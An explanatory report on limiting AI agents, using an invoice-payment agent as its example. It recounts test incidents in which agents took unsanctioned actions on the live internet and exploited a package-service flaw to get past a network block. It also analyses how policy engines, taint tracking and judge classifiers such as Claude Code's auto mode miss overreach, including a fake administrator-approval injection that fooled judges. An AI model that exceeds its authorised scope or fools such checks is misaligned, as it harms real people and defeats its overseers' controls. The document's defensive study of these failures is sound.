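On 28 July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, noticed unusual data leaving one of its test systems. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), AISI had run a cybersecurity challenge 122 times across seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two. AISI found no real-world harm from the actions, but says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on human vigilance.

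AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so they could download tools for the task, and none of them broke out of its sandbox. AISI had not anticipated that an agent would use the connection to act on real people. It had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and, by its own account, did not reassess it quickly enough. Bhushan calls this an authority failure, in which an agent does more than anyone meant it to without defeating any control. The invoice agent could fail in the same way if someone gave it open web access just to download bills from vendors' websites.

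In the four Anthropic cases, by contrast, the connection was open by mistake. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the error to a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that built the tests. Neither company noticed at the time. Anthropic found three of the cases in July, when it reviewed 141,006 test runs after a disclosure by OpenAI. It did not find the fourth, which dated from January, until August.

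Anthropic's July report described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. Anthropic revised this view in September, after concluding that the models' reasoning was biased towards treating the real internet as a simulation. But it still believes the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. Anthropic also acknowledges that it relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It now asks outside testers to block internet access by default and verify the configuration before every evaluation.

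In the test whose disclosure prompted Anthropic's review, OpenAI (2026) had deliberately blocked direct internet access and left only one path out, through a service for installing software packages. Its models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and used it to get past the block. The security of any exception to a network block therefore depends on the software that handles it.

These incidents don't indicate how often an invoice agent would misbehave. The models were doing offensive security exercises with some of their usual safeguards switched off, and AISI says it cannot yet estimate how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. The evidence about boundaries applies more widely, because a company can misconfigure a network for any kind of agent. The invoice agent's builder should try to reach a forbidden address from inside the sandbox and confirm that the connection fails.

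### What the limits cost

The clearest published figures on cost come from the AI developer Anthropic, which temporarily moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy while its product teams paused most new features. That effort went far beyond limits on agents and included protecting the company's models and customer data, so the figures are of little use for estimating the cost of securing one invoice agent. OpenAI accepted slower research in return for stricter controls after its own incident, but gave no figure.

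An ordinary company can use existing standards for much of the work. NIST names OAuth 2.0, which gives a program limited permission to act for a user, and SPIFFE, which gives running programs identities that other programs can verify. Someone still has to set up the token exchange, register each tool and maintain the network exceptions as suppliers change.

The limits also block legitimate work. If a vendor starts sending links to its bills on a website instead of emailing them, the network block prevents the agent from fetching them. A new vendor has to wait for someone to approve its account, and a genuine $35,000 bill exceeds the limit in Rule 2. The limits are working as designed in each case, but a clerk dealing with an angry supplier may think the tool is broken.

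The clerk might then give the company's bank login to a personal AI assistant, which would bypass nearly every limit described here. OpenAI warns about this drift to less governed tools, and NIST says the secure way to use a consumer product must also be the easy way. Neither measures how often people switch, so the size of the problem is unknown. OpenAI recommends telling operators which boundary blocked a task and what evidence would justify an exception, and preferring temporary permission to permanent access. For instance, a manager could give the agent access to the vendor's website for one afternoon.

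Leaving out a tool takes almost no work, and a list of approved accounts may be just a setting at the bank. Token exchange takes more work, and for a single agent with five tools it probably prevents less harm than the payment cap. A small company could reasonably start with a separate login, a short tool list, a blocked network and caps on payments. It could add token exchange when it has more agents, as long as it keeps any longer-lived keys out of the model's context until then.

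## Written rules checked before each action

Even if every access limit works, the invoice agent could pay an approved vendor for work nobody ordered. Written rules can catch such payments by checking each proposed action against facts about the business, such as whether a purchase order covers the bill.

A policy engine tests each proposed call against the rules, using a set of trusted facts, and returns a verdict.

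### From a proposed call to a verdict

This is Rule 1 in Rego, the language of an open-source engine called Open Policy Agent:

```rego
package invoice_agent

default verdict := "deny"

verdict := "allow" if {
    input.tool == "submit_payment"
    some entry in data.approved_accounts
    entry.vendor == input.args.vendor
    entry.account == input.args.account
}
```

`input` holds the agent's proposed call, and `data` holds facts the company supplies. Suppose the agent proposes to pay vendor 4417 at an account ending in 8830. The engine searches the approved list for an entry with both that vendor and that account. If it finds one, the verdict is `allow`. If a fraudster has changed the account number, no entry matches, so the `default` line applies and the verdict is `deny`. The same happens if the call has no account number.

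Amazon's Cedar language can express the same rule. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) groups Cedar and Rego with tools that base decisions on identity, group membership and the properties of the thing requested. The paper's own system, FORGE, also bases decisions on what led up to an action. Its rules are written in Datalog, a database query language in which every evaluation finishes and gives a single answer.

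In a policy with many rules, a new rule can undo an old one. If the finance team adds a second `allow` rule to the fragment above, for any payment under $500, a $300 payment to an unlisted account will go through, because one matching `allow` is enough. *LEANGUARD* avoids this by separating permits from requirements. An action needs at least one permit, but it must also meet every requirement that applies, match no prohibition and cause no errors during the check. If Rule 1 is a requirement, no later permit can override it, and a reviewer can rely on it without reading the rest of the policy.

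### Totals and sequences

Rule 1 needs no memory. As long as the approved list stays the same, two identical payment requests get the same answer, whatever the agent did in between. Rule 2 needs a running total for each vendor and each day:

```rego
within_daily_cap if {
    input.args.amount > 0
    input.paid_today + input.args.amount <= 20000
}
```

The verdict rule would then list `within_daily_cap` among its conditions. The first line stops a negative amount from lowering the total and making room for more payments. If `paid_today` is missing, the condition fails and the default `deny` applies.

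The harness can supply that total with each call, as Microsoft's engine requires, or the engine can keep the history itself. Either way, the company has to decide what counts as "today". Under a calendar-day rule, the agent could pay a vendor $20,000 at 23:59 and another $20,000 two minutes later. The date also has to come from a clock the agent cannot set.

Payments still in progress should count too, as they do in the company's own payment service. *LEANGUARD* records a reservation for each allowed call before the tool runs. It keeps the reservation if the outcome is unknown, and does not retry the call automatically.

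Other rules with memory concern the order of events. The company might want the agent to look up the purchase order before paying an invoice, and to pay each invoice only once. *LEANGUARD* can test whether something happened at the previous step, at any earlier point, or continuously since some event. It can also restrict the test to one resource, so looking up the order for one invoice does not permit the agent to pay another.

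*VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a violation that can be detected only from the history of an agent's calls. The agent was processing dashcam video to mark moving objects for a self-driving car. It estimated the camera's own motion and used the estimate to produce the final file, but skipped a required validation of the estimate. Every call was legitimate on its own, and the final file passed its format check.

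VIGIL detects this by listing everything the agent has done as logical facts and translating the rule into a formula. A solver, a program that looks for contradictions, then checks whether the facts and the formula can both be true. If they can't, the solver identifies the step at fault, and the harness can block that step before it runs.

### Rules that no gate can enforce

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, works out which rules a gate can enforce by acting before irreversible actions. The gate must never let a violation through or interfere with a run that complies. Ray proves that a gate with correct facts can meet both requirements only if every violation shows at a definite step and the gate can store enough information to detect that step. Rules 1 and 2 qualify because the forbidden payment is itself the violation. Rule 4 also qualifies because the violation is accepting a renewal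 without prior approval.

The rule "Every payment is eventually confirmed" does not qualify, because a confirmation could still arrive after any length of time, so the rule never definitely fails. The gate also has to allow or block the payment before anyone can know whether a confirmation will come. Allowing it may lose the money if no confirmation arrives, while blocking it may stop a payment that the bank would have confirmed.

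Earlier work on monitoring programs got around this by holding an action back and releasing it when the matching event arrived. That helps only if the action can wait. A payment, for example, can't be held until the bank confirms it, because the bank has to receive it first. Ray also shows that letting the gate rewrite actions, or decide partly at random, does not extend what it can enforce.

The company can usually substitute a rule about a definite step, such as "make no second payment to a vendor until the bank has confirmed the first". Otherwise it can only detect a violation afterwards. VIGIL immediately blocks forbidden steps and steps whose preconditions haven't been met, but if a later step could still fulfil a duty, it checks that duty only when the run ends.

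Ray also shows that, for some counting rules, no program can determine in every case whether a rule can ever fire. This is a basic check to make before using a policy, since a limit with a typo might never stop anything. Two totals are enough to make the check impossible in general if they can go down as well as up and the rules can test them for zero. Rules with two such totals can simulate any computer program, and no general method can determine whether an arbitrary program will ever stop.

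The check is always possible for counting rules if totals can only rise, a payment to one vendor changes only that vendor's totals, and each rule compares totals only with fixed numbers. A total's exact size no longer matters once it has passed its limit, and one vendor can stand in for all the others, so the number of cases to search is finite. The search may still be slow for a large policy.

Rule 2 fits these restrictions, but it would break them if it subtracted refunds from the total. It would also break them if it compared two vendors' totals, because the gap between two rising numbers can shrink as well as grow. The engine could still apply either version to a live payment with simple arithmetic. The company would lose only the assurance that software can always analyse the policy in advance, which it could keep by capping total payments without subtracting refunds.

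### Where the data came from

To enforce some rules, the engine must track which text influenced which value, because the current call and the list of earlier calls don't show this. Suppose the company wants to stop text in outside emails from setting a payment's bank account. The software would label each email "untrusted" as it arrives and label the company's vendor records "trusted". When the agent proposes a payment, the engine traces the account number to its source. The payment can proceed if the number came from the vendor record, but the engine refuses it if the number came from the email.

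The label also has to follow the data through intermediate steps. The agent might copy the account number from the email into a note, then read the note an hour later. In Datalog, where `:-` means "if" and a comma means "and", two lines adapted from FORGE handle a chain of any length, and a third applies the rule to payments:

```
Tainted(e) :- UntrustedInput(e).
Tainted(e) :- DependsOn(e, d), Tainted(d).
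Deny(p)    :- Payment(p), AccountFrom(p, e), Tainted(e).
```

The first line marks the email as tainted. The second marks anything that depends on a tainted item, including the note and whatever the agent later derives from it. The third denies a payment if its account number came from a tainted item.

The technique, called information-flow control, dates from the 1970s. Two 2025 systems, CaMeL and FIDES, applied it to agents. CaMeL, by Debenedetti and colleagues, fixes the plan before the agent processes untrusted data. An invoice can then supply values for the planned steps but cannot add new steps. Tags on the data restrict where each value may go. FIDES, by Costa and colleagues, labels data by trustworthiness and confidentiality. It can also hide tool results from the model and reveal them selectively, because anything the model reads may influence everything it writes afterwards.

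The main difficulty with labels is that once an outside email is in the model's context, no software can tell which of the model's later words it affected. The cautious response is to treat all of those words as untrusted, so the FIDES policy forbids any consequential action once the context contains such an email. This would prevent an invoice agent from paying any bill it reads directly.

Palumbo and colleagues measured how much runtime enforcement reduces task completion on AgentDojo, a set of 97 office, banking and travel tasks with optional injection attacks. The agent completed 83.7% of the ordinary tasks without enforcement and 33.2% with the FIDES policy. With a finer policy, which checks whether the user asked for the action and where its target came from, it completed 62.5%. Attacks succeeded less than 1% of the time under both policies. The researchers ran both policies inside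 FORGE, so the results compare two sets of rules rather than two complete products.

A more detailed policy for the invoice agent would treat each field separately. The bank account should come only from the vendor record. The easiest way to ensure this is a payment tool that accepts a vendor number and looks up the account itself, so the model never supplies the account number. The amount has to come from the vendor, who decides what to bill. Banning untrusted text from that field would stop every payment, so the engine should compare the amount with the purchase order.

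For bank accounts, Rule 1 already catches most of what a label would catch, and it is much simpler. Labels are more useful for Rule 3, where no approved list exists for the contents of an email. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) shows how labels work for an agent that runs commands. The agent first uploads a harmless report, which the engine allows. It then copies a confidential inventory over the report and runs the same upload command again. The engine refuses because the "sensitive" label moved with the copy.

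Tether checks the effects of a command because its text may not reveal what it does. It runs the command in a disposable copy of the file system, holds any network requests, and monitors which files the program opens and what it tries to send. If the policy allows those effects, Tether applies them, and otherwise it discards them. Sistla and colleagues contrast this with Dogwood, an August 2026 extension of Cedar from Amazon Web Services that applies rules to the history of tool calls. Dogwood keeps no lasting labels on files, so its rules can follow data through only a fixed number of copies.

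### How well the systems work

The first version of FORGE appeared in February 2026, VIGIL in June, and LEANGUARD and Tether in November. Their tests differ too much to rank the four.

| System | Test | Safety result | Effect on legitimate work |
|---|---|---|---|
| FORGE, by Palumbo and colleagues | AgentDojo | Successful attacks fell from 14.1% to 0.9% | Tasks completed fell from 83.7% to 62.5% |
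| VIGIL, by Li and colleagues | 152 labelled runs of agents using add-on skills | Detected 95.8% of violations | 89.6% of its alarms were correct |
| *LEANGUARD* | τ²-bench, simulated customer service | Forbidden calls that took effect fell from at least 33 to none | Tasks completed fell from 72.7% to 70.9%, which could be chance |
| *LEANGUARD* | DTap, attacks on agents in seven fields | Direct injections that succeeded fell from 57.9% to 5.9% | Tasks completed fell from 53.1% to 12.5% |
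| Tether, by Sistla and colleagues | Replayed runs from two coding benchmarks | Blocked all 344 attacks that it could model | Blocked 4.7% of 1,590 harmless runs |

LEANGUARD's zero on τ²-bench was guaranteed, because the test counted only calls that its own policy forbids. The drop in task completion is more informative. On DTap, completion fell sharply because the researchers gave the agents permission to read but not to write, so any task that required a booking or a trade failed. In telecom, where ordinary tasks rarely need write access, completion stayed at 75% while successful direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%. The overall drop in completion therefore reflects the read-only policy more than the engine.

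A policy can help an agent finish its work. Palumbo and colleagues also ran FORGE on τ²-bench, where task success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% for airline customers and from 86.3% to 87.4% for retail. When the engine refused a call, it gave the agent the reason, so the agent could correct the mistake. *LEANGUARD* compared bare refusals with refusals that included the broken rule and a hint, and found that adding this information reduced blocked calls from 983 to 719.

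A check on tool calls cannot stop an agent from causing harm through what it says. In all 289 attacks that succeeded on DTap despite LEANGUARD, the engine had allowed no call that changed anything, and the harm was in the agent's words, such as a misreported bill.

Tether's perfect score may not hold on new runs, because Sistla and colleagues refined the policy on the benchmark's own runs. The score also covers only runs in which Tether could trace and model every action. They estimate that 28.2% of runs on one benchmark and 22.1% on the other require a check that interprets content, for example to spot malicious code in a file the agent may edit. Still, on the runs within Tether's scope, a judging model from Claude Code caught only 91.6% of attacks, and 89.2% when given the full policy.

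The checks themselves can be very fast. With 32 agents running at once, FORGE's median delay was 0.72 milliseconds, measured from the agent's side. Most of the added time comes from the agent retrying after a refusal. Average time per AgentDojo run rose from 5.9 to 7.7 seconds, a minor delay for a task such as paying an invoice. *LEANGUARD* does not report a delay per check. Tether's tracing adds much more overhead, and Sistla and colleagues acknowledge that it slowed their experiments.

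### What the proofs cover

LEANGUARD and Tether both use Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. They use it to prove different things, so a buyer who hears "formally verified" should ask the supplier what has been proved.

The main proof in *LEANGUARD* shows that, for every possible policy and history, the engine allows an action only if the action satisfies the policy's formal meaning. This includes a guarantee that the engine blocks the action if a relevant check hits an error. Lean checks the proof once, when someone builds the policy, so the proof doesn't slow down individual calls. For the invoice agent, such a proof would rule out a bug that makes the engine add up Rule 2's total correctly and then ignore it. It would not show that $20,000 is the right limit, or that the written rule matches what the finance director meant.

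Sistla and colleagues prove similar properties of Tether's engine, including that no other rule can bypass a required policy. They also prove seven consequences of the specific policy they tested. One is that if the agent's context contains no data labelled secret at the start, none will enter it, however many steps the agent takes. A risk owner would find this second kind of proof more useful, because it concerns an outcome. The equivalent for the invoice agent would be a proof that no sequence of allowed payments can send one vendor more than $20,000 in a day.

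Tether's proofs cover abstract actions such as "copy" and "upload", but not the software that watches a running program and decides which of these actions took place. Sistla and colleagues tested this software with randomly generated commands and with an attacking agent. The attacker initially succeeded 40% of the time, partly because Tether had missed hard links, which give one file a second name. After three rounds of fixes, the attacker no longer succeeded. That is good evidence, but it comes from ten tasks and is not a proof.

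The argument for FORGE's guarantee is based on its design. If every relevant action passes through the engine and the facts are accurate, an action that the policy denies never runs. VIGIL relies on its solver to decide correctly whether a recorded history breaks a rule. But a language model drafts those rules from written instructions, so even a correct solver can apply a badly drafted rule.

### When the facts are wrong

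All these guarantees depend on the facts being true. If the approved list contains a fraudster's account, the engine will correctly apply Rule 1 and pay the fraudster. Such errors are the main objection to written rules, and some occurred in the experiments. In the LEANGUARD tests, a separate model simulated the screen where customers confirm a purchase. It sometimes recorded an approval without the customer's spending limit, and the engine accepted the record.

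One response is to take facts only from systems that the agent cannot influence. *LEANGUARD* reads the live database before each decision and never treats text in a tool's output as evidence, so a statement in an invoice that a manager has already approved it has no effect. Each confirmation also covers one exact action and can be used only once, so an approval for a $900 renewal cannot authorise a $9,000 one.

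A simple engine with good facts can also be more reliable than a sophisticated model. A judging model that reviewed the LEANGUARD runs flagged 18 activations of phone roaming as violations. The engine had allowed them because the phone system's data showed that the customers' lines were abroad, which the judging model did not take into account.

In uncertain cases, the software can err towards blocking. If a program reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats the second as containing data from the first. This causes some false blocks. For example, when an agent searches a whole disk for a word, Tether treats the agent as having read every secret file on the disk. Palumbo and colleagues accept the same trade-off in FORGE because recording a nonexistent dependency may block a harmless action, but missing a real one could let a forbidden action through.

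These checks don't protect the company if somebody corrupts the records they rely on. A caller who impersonates a vendor and persuades a clerk to change the vendor's bank details defeats Rule 1 without touching the agent or the engine. The same call would have worked before the company had an agent, and the defence is still to ring the vendor back on a known number before changing the record. With written rules, the company has to protect a few records, which it already had to do, instead of trusting a model's reading of every invoice. For most companies, tighter control over who can edit the vendor list would prevent more fraud than a machine-checked proof of the engine.

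That reply works for Rules 1 and 2 because the facts they depend on are in a vendor list and a bank ledger. It works for Rule 4 to the extent that the purchasing records are complete. No such record exists for Rule 3, and Ray uses almost the same rule as an example of one that depends on a fallible judge.

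## Models that judge an agent's actions

For Rule 3, the company needs a judging model, or judge, to rate how likely an outgoing message is to contain personal data. The judge will sometimes block harmless messages and sometimes miss forbidden ones, so the company has to decide how many of each mistake to accept.

### Why Rule 3 has no exact test

Two clerks who check an account number against the approved list will get the same answer, but they may disagree about what counts as personal data, and so may people who label test data. *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (Hsu and Berlin, 2026) explains that public datasets can differ on whether to count the last four digits of a card number or a business phone number.

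Hsu and Berlin of Cisco wrote a detailed definition for each of 12 kinds of identifier and had a language model relabel the data using them. On one benchmark, the relabeling dropped well over half of the examples originally labeled as passport numbers, and well over half in each of four other categories. Many of the dropped passport examples were strings like "YV9022888" in sentences with nothing to suggest a passport. Two other models then reviewed a sample of the dropped examples, and each agreed with the new labels only about 70% of the time.

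The same words can also be harmless in one message and leak personal data in another. According to *REDACT* (2026), which introduces a test set in 25 languages, no earlier public benchmark recorded whether a mention of personal data was a real disclosure, a hypothetical, a redacted version or a partial one.

OpenAI (2026) released Privacy Filter, a free model that marks eight kinds of personal data and secrets in text. On one benchmark, it found 98% of the labelled items, and 94% of what it marked was correct. In OpenAI's demonstration, which uses a business email, the filter masks the names and the phone number, but also a product's launch date and a project file number. Under OpenAI's definition, the filter should mark a date only if it identifies a private person. An invoice agent with this filter might send vendors emails with the invoice number missing.

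None of the eight categories covers health, so if the agent tells a vendor that its usual contact is recovering from surgery, the filter masks nothing. OpenAI warns that the filter does not guarantee compliance and that organisations may need to retrain it to fit their own definitions. The company therefore has to decide what Rule 3 means before it can choose or evaluate a judge.

### From a score to a verdict

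A judge usually produces a number, and the guardrail blocks anything that scores at or above a threshold. Privacy Filter computes a probability for each possible label on each fragment of text. With a general-purpose model, the harness can prompt it with a yes-or-no question, such as whether an email contains personal data, and use the probability the model assigns to "yes" as its next word.

Suppose a judge gives these invented scores to four emails from the invoice agent:

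| Outgoing email | Breaks Rule 3? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "We will pay invoice 2210 on Friday." | No | 0.02 |
| "Your usual contact is recovering from surgery." | Yes | 0.45 |
| "Please quote reference 4417-2090-81." | No | 0.60 |
| "Dan's home address is 12 Elm Road." | Yes | 0.97 |

With a threshold of 0.7, the guardrail blocks the email containing the home address but misses the one mentioning the surgery. With a threshold of 0.4, it blocks both, but also the harmless email containing the reference number. No threshold gets all four emails right, because a harmless one scored higher than a forbidden one. Moving the threshold only changes which mistakes the guardrail makes. A better judge would less often score a harmless email above a forbidden one.

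Asking a model how confident it is does not produce a usable score. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), judges assessed whether phone-operating agents had completed their tasks, and reported high confidence in 95–100% of verdicts. Counting votes from six judging methods worked better. When the researchers required three votes to accept a run as successful, they found 93.3% of the successful runs, and 90.0% of the runs they accepted were real successes. Requiring five votes raised the share of accepted runs that were real successes to 95.1%, but found only 67.4% of the successful runs.

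Suppliers' default thresholds make products hard to compare. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) points out that comparing them at default settings measures where each supplier put the threshold, and recommends choosing a threshold to fit a stated limit on false blocks. Hsu and Berlin did this by running each detector on 100,000 real chatbot conversations and setting its threshold to meet a common limit on false alarms. The company could do the same with a few months of emails that its accounts staff have sent to vendors.

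### How auto mode works

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked the user for permission before running a command or changing a file. Auto mode gives most of those decisions to a judge model. Auto mode became the default on most individual and team plans in August 2026, and it is unusually well documented for a commercial guardrail.

Many actions never reach the judge. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the agent can read and search files without a check. It can also edit files inside the project unchecked, because the user can review and undo those edits with version control. The judge, which Anthropic calls the transcript classifier, checks everything else, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools.

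The harness gives the classifier the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It removes the agent's messages, so the agent can't argue that an action is safe or that the user has already approved it. It also removes tool results, because an attacker's text usually arrives in them. If a file contains instructions to post passwords to a website, the classifier never receives the file, but it can still detect that the user didn't ask to send passwords anywhere.

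A classifier that doesn't see the agent's messages or tool results can't tell where a value came from. If the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier can't distinguish a job number the agent looked up from one it made up. In Anthropic's tests, adding the agent's messages and tool results made the classifier worse at catching overreach. Giving it only the tool calls produced the fewest misses, but it then blocked actions the user had plainly requested.

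This design would have to change for an invoice agent. To apply Rule 4, the judge needs information about whether a bill is for a renewal, but that information is in the invoice, which is a tool result. The harness would have to supply the relevant contract or purchase order from the purchasing system instead.

The classifier works in two stages. In the first, it answers only yes or no, with instructions to err towards blocking. If it flags the action, the same model examines the same material again and reasons in writing before it decides. Most actions pass the first stage and skip the slower second one.

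After a block, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way rather than try to get around the block. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the agent must stop and leave the decision to the user. If no user is present, the harness ends the process.

The limit matters because an agent that keeps trying will eventually get a dangerous action past the judge. If a judge misses 17% of dangerous actions and its mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of three attempts gets through is 1 − 0.83³, or 43%. Real attempts resemble one another, so the true figure could be well below that.

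Blocking an action can also change what the agent does next. Ray ran an agent on 389 tasks containing attacks, with and without a small judging model. The attack succeeded only without the judge in 34 tasks, and only with it in five. Testing the judge on recorded actions would not reveal those five, because the agent can't react to blocks.

Auto mode also has a separate probe that scans tool results for text that looks like an injection and, if it finds any, adds a warning to the agent's context. The agent can ignore this warning, but the harness enforces the classifier's blocks.

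### Ten thousand calls a day

In March 2026 Anthropic reported that the full classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls from its employees' sessions. It missed 17% of 52 real overreaching actions and 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data. The first stage alone missed 6.6% of the overreaching actions and 1.8% of the leak attempts, but it wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary calls.

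Suppose an organisation's agents make 10,000 calls a day, of which 10 are dangerous, and these rates hold:

| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Safe calls blocked, out of 9,990 | About 849 | About 40 |
| Dangerous calls missed, out of 10 | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| Dangerous calls blocked, out of 10 | 9.3 | 8.3 |
| Share of blocks that are correct | About 1 in 92 | About 1 in 6 |

The second stage prevents about 800 false blocks a day and lets through one more dangerous call. Moving a threshold involves the same trade-off. It is probably worthwhile for a coding agent because, although a false block usually only forces a retry, few people would keep using a tool that refused one call in twelve.

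Even if the model blocks only 0.4% of safe calls, most blocks are mistakes, because safe calls outnumber dangerous ones by about a thousand to one. If only one call a day were dangerous, about one block in 49 would be correct. The team that handles alerts should therefore not treat each block as an incident. The invoice agent has the same problem if nearly all its emails are harmless, as is likely.

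The 17% is the least certain of these figures. It is based on about nine misses among 52 actions, all from sessions where an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards. The sample therefore excludes overreach that nobody noticed, and a judge may well miss the same subtle cases that people do.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to overwriting the project's history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but found no wording that did more good than harm.

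### The test that found 81% misses

An independent test in April produced a far worse figure, with auto mode allowing 81.0% of the actions that went beyond the permitted targets. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 infrastructure tasks in auto mode, such as cancelling old jobs, restarting services and deleting stored files. They made the requests deliberately ambiguous and put forbidden targets right beside permitted ones. The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something. Auto mode allowed 115 of the 142 that went beyond the permitted targets and blocked 22 of the 111 that didn't (19.8%).

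Part of the difference from Anthropic's 17% is that the classifier never received 93 of the actions, because they were edits to files inside the project, which auto mode allows automatically. For example, when the agent couldn't find the command for deleting a stored object, it edited the file that listed the objects. Anthropic exempts such edits because version control can undo them, but that reason is weaker when the file controls a live system. The exemption explains only a little of the gap, though. On the 160 actions the classifier did check, it still missed 70.3% of those it should have blocked and blocked 31.9% of those it should have allowed.

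The choice of cases explains more of the difference between the two rates. Anthropic's 52 actions came from ordinary work, and somebody had recognised each one as overreach. Ji and colleagues built their cases to be on the boundary of what the user had authorised, and they caution against comparing the two rates directly.

A later study, *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), reran the 128 tasks on newer versions of Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code, and found a more basic reason. Across the three products, 132 of the 143 forbidden actions broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in any earlier tool output. Claude Code's checker missed 13 of 24 forbidden actions (54%) and blocked 37% of permitted ones.

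In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old files for a range of tickets. Under the answer key, the agent may delete only that user's own files, but the user doesn't say whose files to delete, so no judge could work out the rule from what it received. None of the three checkers blocked forbidden actions at a significantly different rate from permitted ones, so they did little better than guessing on these tasks.

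Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request stating the permitted scope, and had the checkers judge the same actions again:

| Product | Misses, original request | Misses, scope stated | False blocks, original request | False blocks, scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Claude Code's starting miss rate is 67% here rather than 54% because the checker's verdicts vary between runs. In three rounds with the same 24 actions and the original requests, it missed 13, 10 and 16 actions.

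Stating the rule lowered both kinds of error at once, which moving a threshold can't do. It also changed what the agents attempted, and they proposed no forbidden actions in 384 full reruns with the scope stated. Yang and colleagues took the added sentences from the answer key, so the wording was complete and correct. A company's own wording would probably work less well. The 81% is still a poor estimate of how often auto mode fails in normal use, but it is better evidence that a judge cannot enforce a rule missing from its instructions.

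Some errors remained even after the rule was clear. Codex's checker rates both how well the user authorised an action and how risky it is. In one run it approved 16 of 30 medium-risk actions that it had rated as poorly authorised, nearly always citing their small scale or reversibility. A judge for Rule 4 might likewise allow an unapproved renewal because it costs only $40. The rule makes no exception for cheap contracts, so the final decision should not depend on the judge's view of the risk.

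### What a better judge can't fix

Ray proves that, for a given kind of action and the information available about it, each miss rate has a lowest achievable rate of false blocks, whatever judge is used. A cleverer rule, a panel of judges or an extra layer of software can't do better with the same information. The result covers single decisions, where blocking doesn't affect what the agent proposes next.

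Ray tested judges on pairs of cases with identical actions and instructions, where the instruction came from the user in one case and from a tool's output in the other. A judge that receives only the action can do no better than chance on these pairs. When the source was included, a model with 7 billion parameters gave the unauthorised case the higher score in 96.7% of pairs. A model with 3 billion did so in only 56.1%, so including the source doesn't ensure that a judge will use it.

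A stronger model therefore doesn't make up for missing information. When Yang and colleagues gave Codex and Qwen Code stronger checkers without stating the scope, misses didn't fall. Claude Code's misses appeared to fall from 10 to one with Claude Opus 5.5, but only because the new model refused to answer any of the 197 requests that reached the second stage. The product treats a refusal as a block, so false blocks on a separate set of 224 permitted actions rose from 23 to 134. The guardrail failed closed, as it should, but a company that measured only misses would have mistaken this for a large improvement.

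Extra information helps a judge when it is relevant to the rule. When several models were given the same test, adding tool outputs to the original requests barely changed the miss rate, which went from 58% to 62%. Once the requests stated the scope, adding tool outputs cut the miss rate from 9% to 2%, because the judge could then check who owned each target.

Sometimes the judge lacks information about what a command will do. *Shall We Approve? (2026)* describes two cases in which auto mode, running with a substituted classifier model, allowed exactly the command the user had requested. One command also overwrote source code, and the other also deleted three database tables. A judge that received a short report of each command's effects in a sandbox trial run blocked both. For the invoice agent, the equivalent is to give the judge the finished email, with its attachments and actual recipients,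 not just the agent's description of it.

### What calibration can guarantee

A company can set the threshold by trial and error, or calibrate it on labelled cases and get a mathematical guarantee. Suppose it collects 100 emails that broke Rule 3, has the judge score them, and wants to miss no more than 5% of future violations. The standard method takes the highest threshold at which (misses + 1) ÷ (examples + 1) is at most 5%. With 100 examples, that permits up to four misses, since 5 ÷ 101 is just under 5%. Adding 1 to both counts allows for the next, unseen violation.

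If the collected violations and future ones are effectively random draws from the same population, the chance of missing the next violation is at most 5%, however good or bad the judge is. This limit is an average over possible samples, so a company with an unlucky set of examples could do worse. Ray extends the guarantee to whole runs by dividing the target by the number of steps. A 5% limit over ten steps then requires a 0.5% limit at each step, which takes at least 199 examples. Calibrating on complete runs avoids the division but requires a collection of complete runs that resemble future ones.

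The guarantee limits only missed violations, so a guardrail that blocks everything satisfies it. Ray calibrated 23 judges on a small set of test instructions, and at a 5% target every threshold blocked everything. This was partly because the method needs at least 19 violations for a 5% target, and splitting Ray's 35 in half left too few. At a 10% target, one judge missed 1% of violations but wrongly blocked 78% of permitted cases. Few companies will have hundreds of labelled leaks, so most will have to choose between a loose guarantee and many false blocks.

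### Why the guarantee lapses under attack

An attacker writes messages to get a low score from the judge, so the collected violations no longer represent the ones the judge will face. Ray tested this by adding a short false statement of administrator approval to the text the judges received, without changing the violation. At a fixed threshold, the miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of the 11 judges.

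In Ray's bound, the attacker's gain is added to the original target at every step. If an attacker can raise the miss rate by 20 percentage points, a guarantee of at most 5% misses on a single decision weakens to 25%. The company could restore the 5% guarantee by calibrating to a stricter target, but only if it knew the most an attacker could gain and that maximum was below 5 points. Testing can't establish the maximum, because a stronger attack than those tested may exist.

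Auto mode's classifier has some protection because it never receives tool results. A judge for Rule 3 can't have the same protection, since it has to read the outgoing email, which a hijacked agent would have written.

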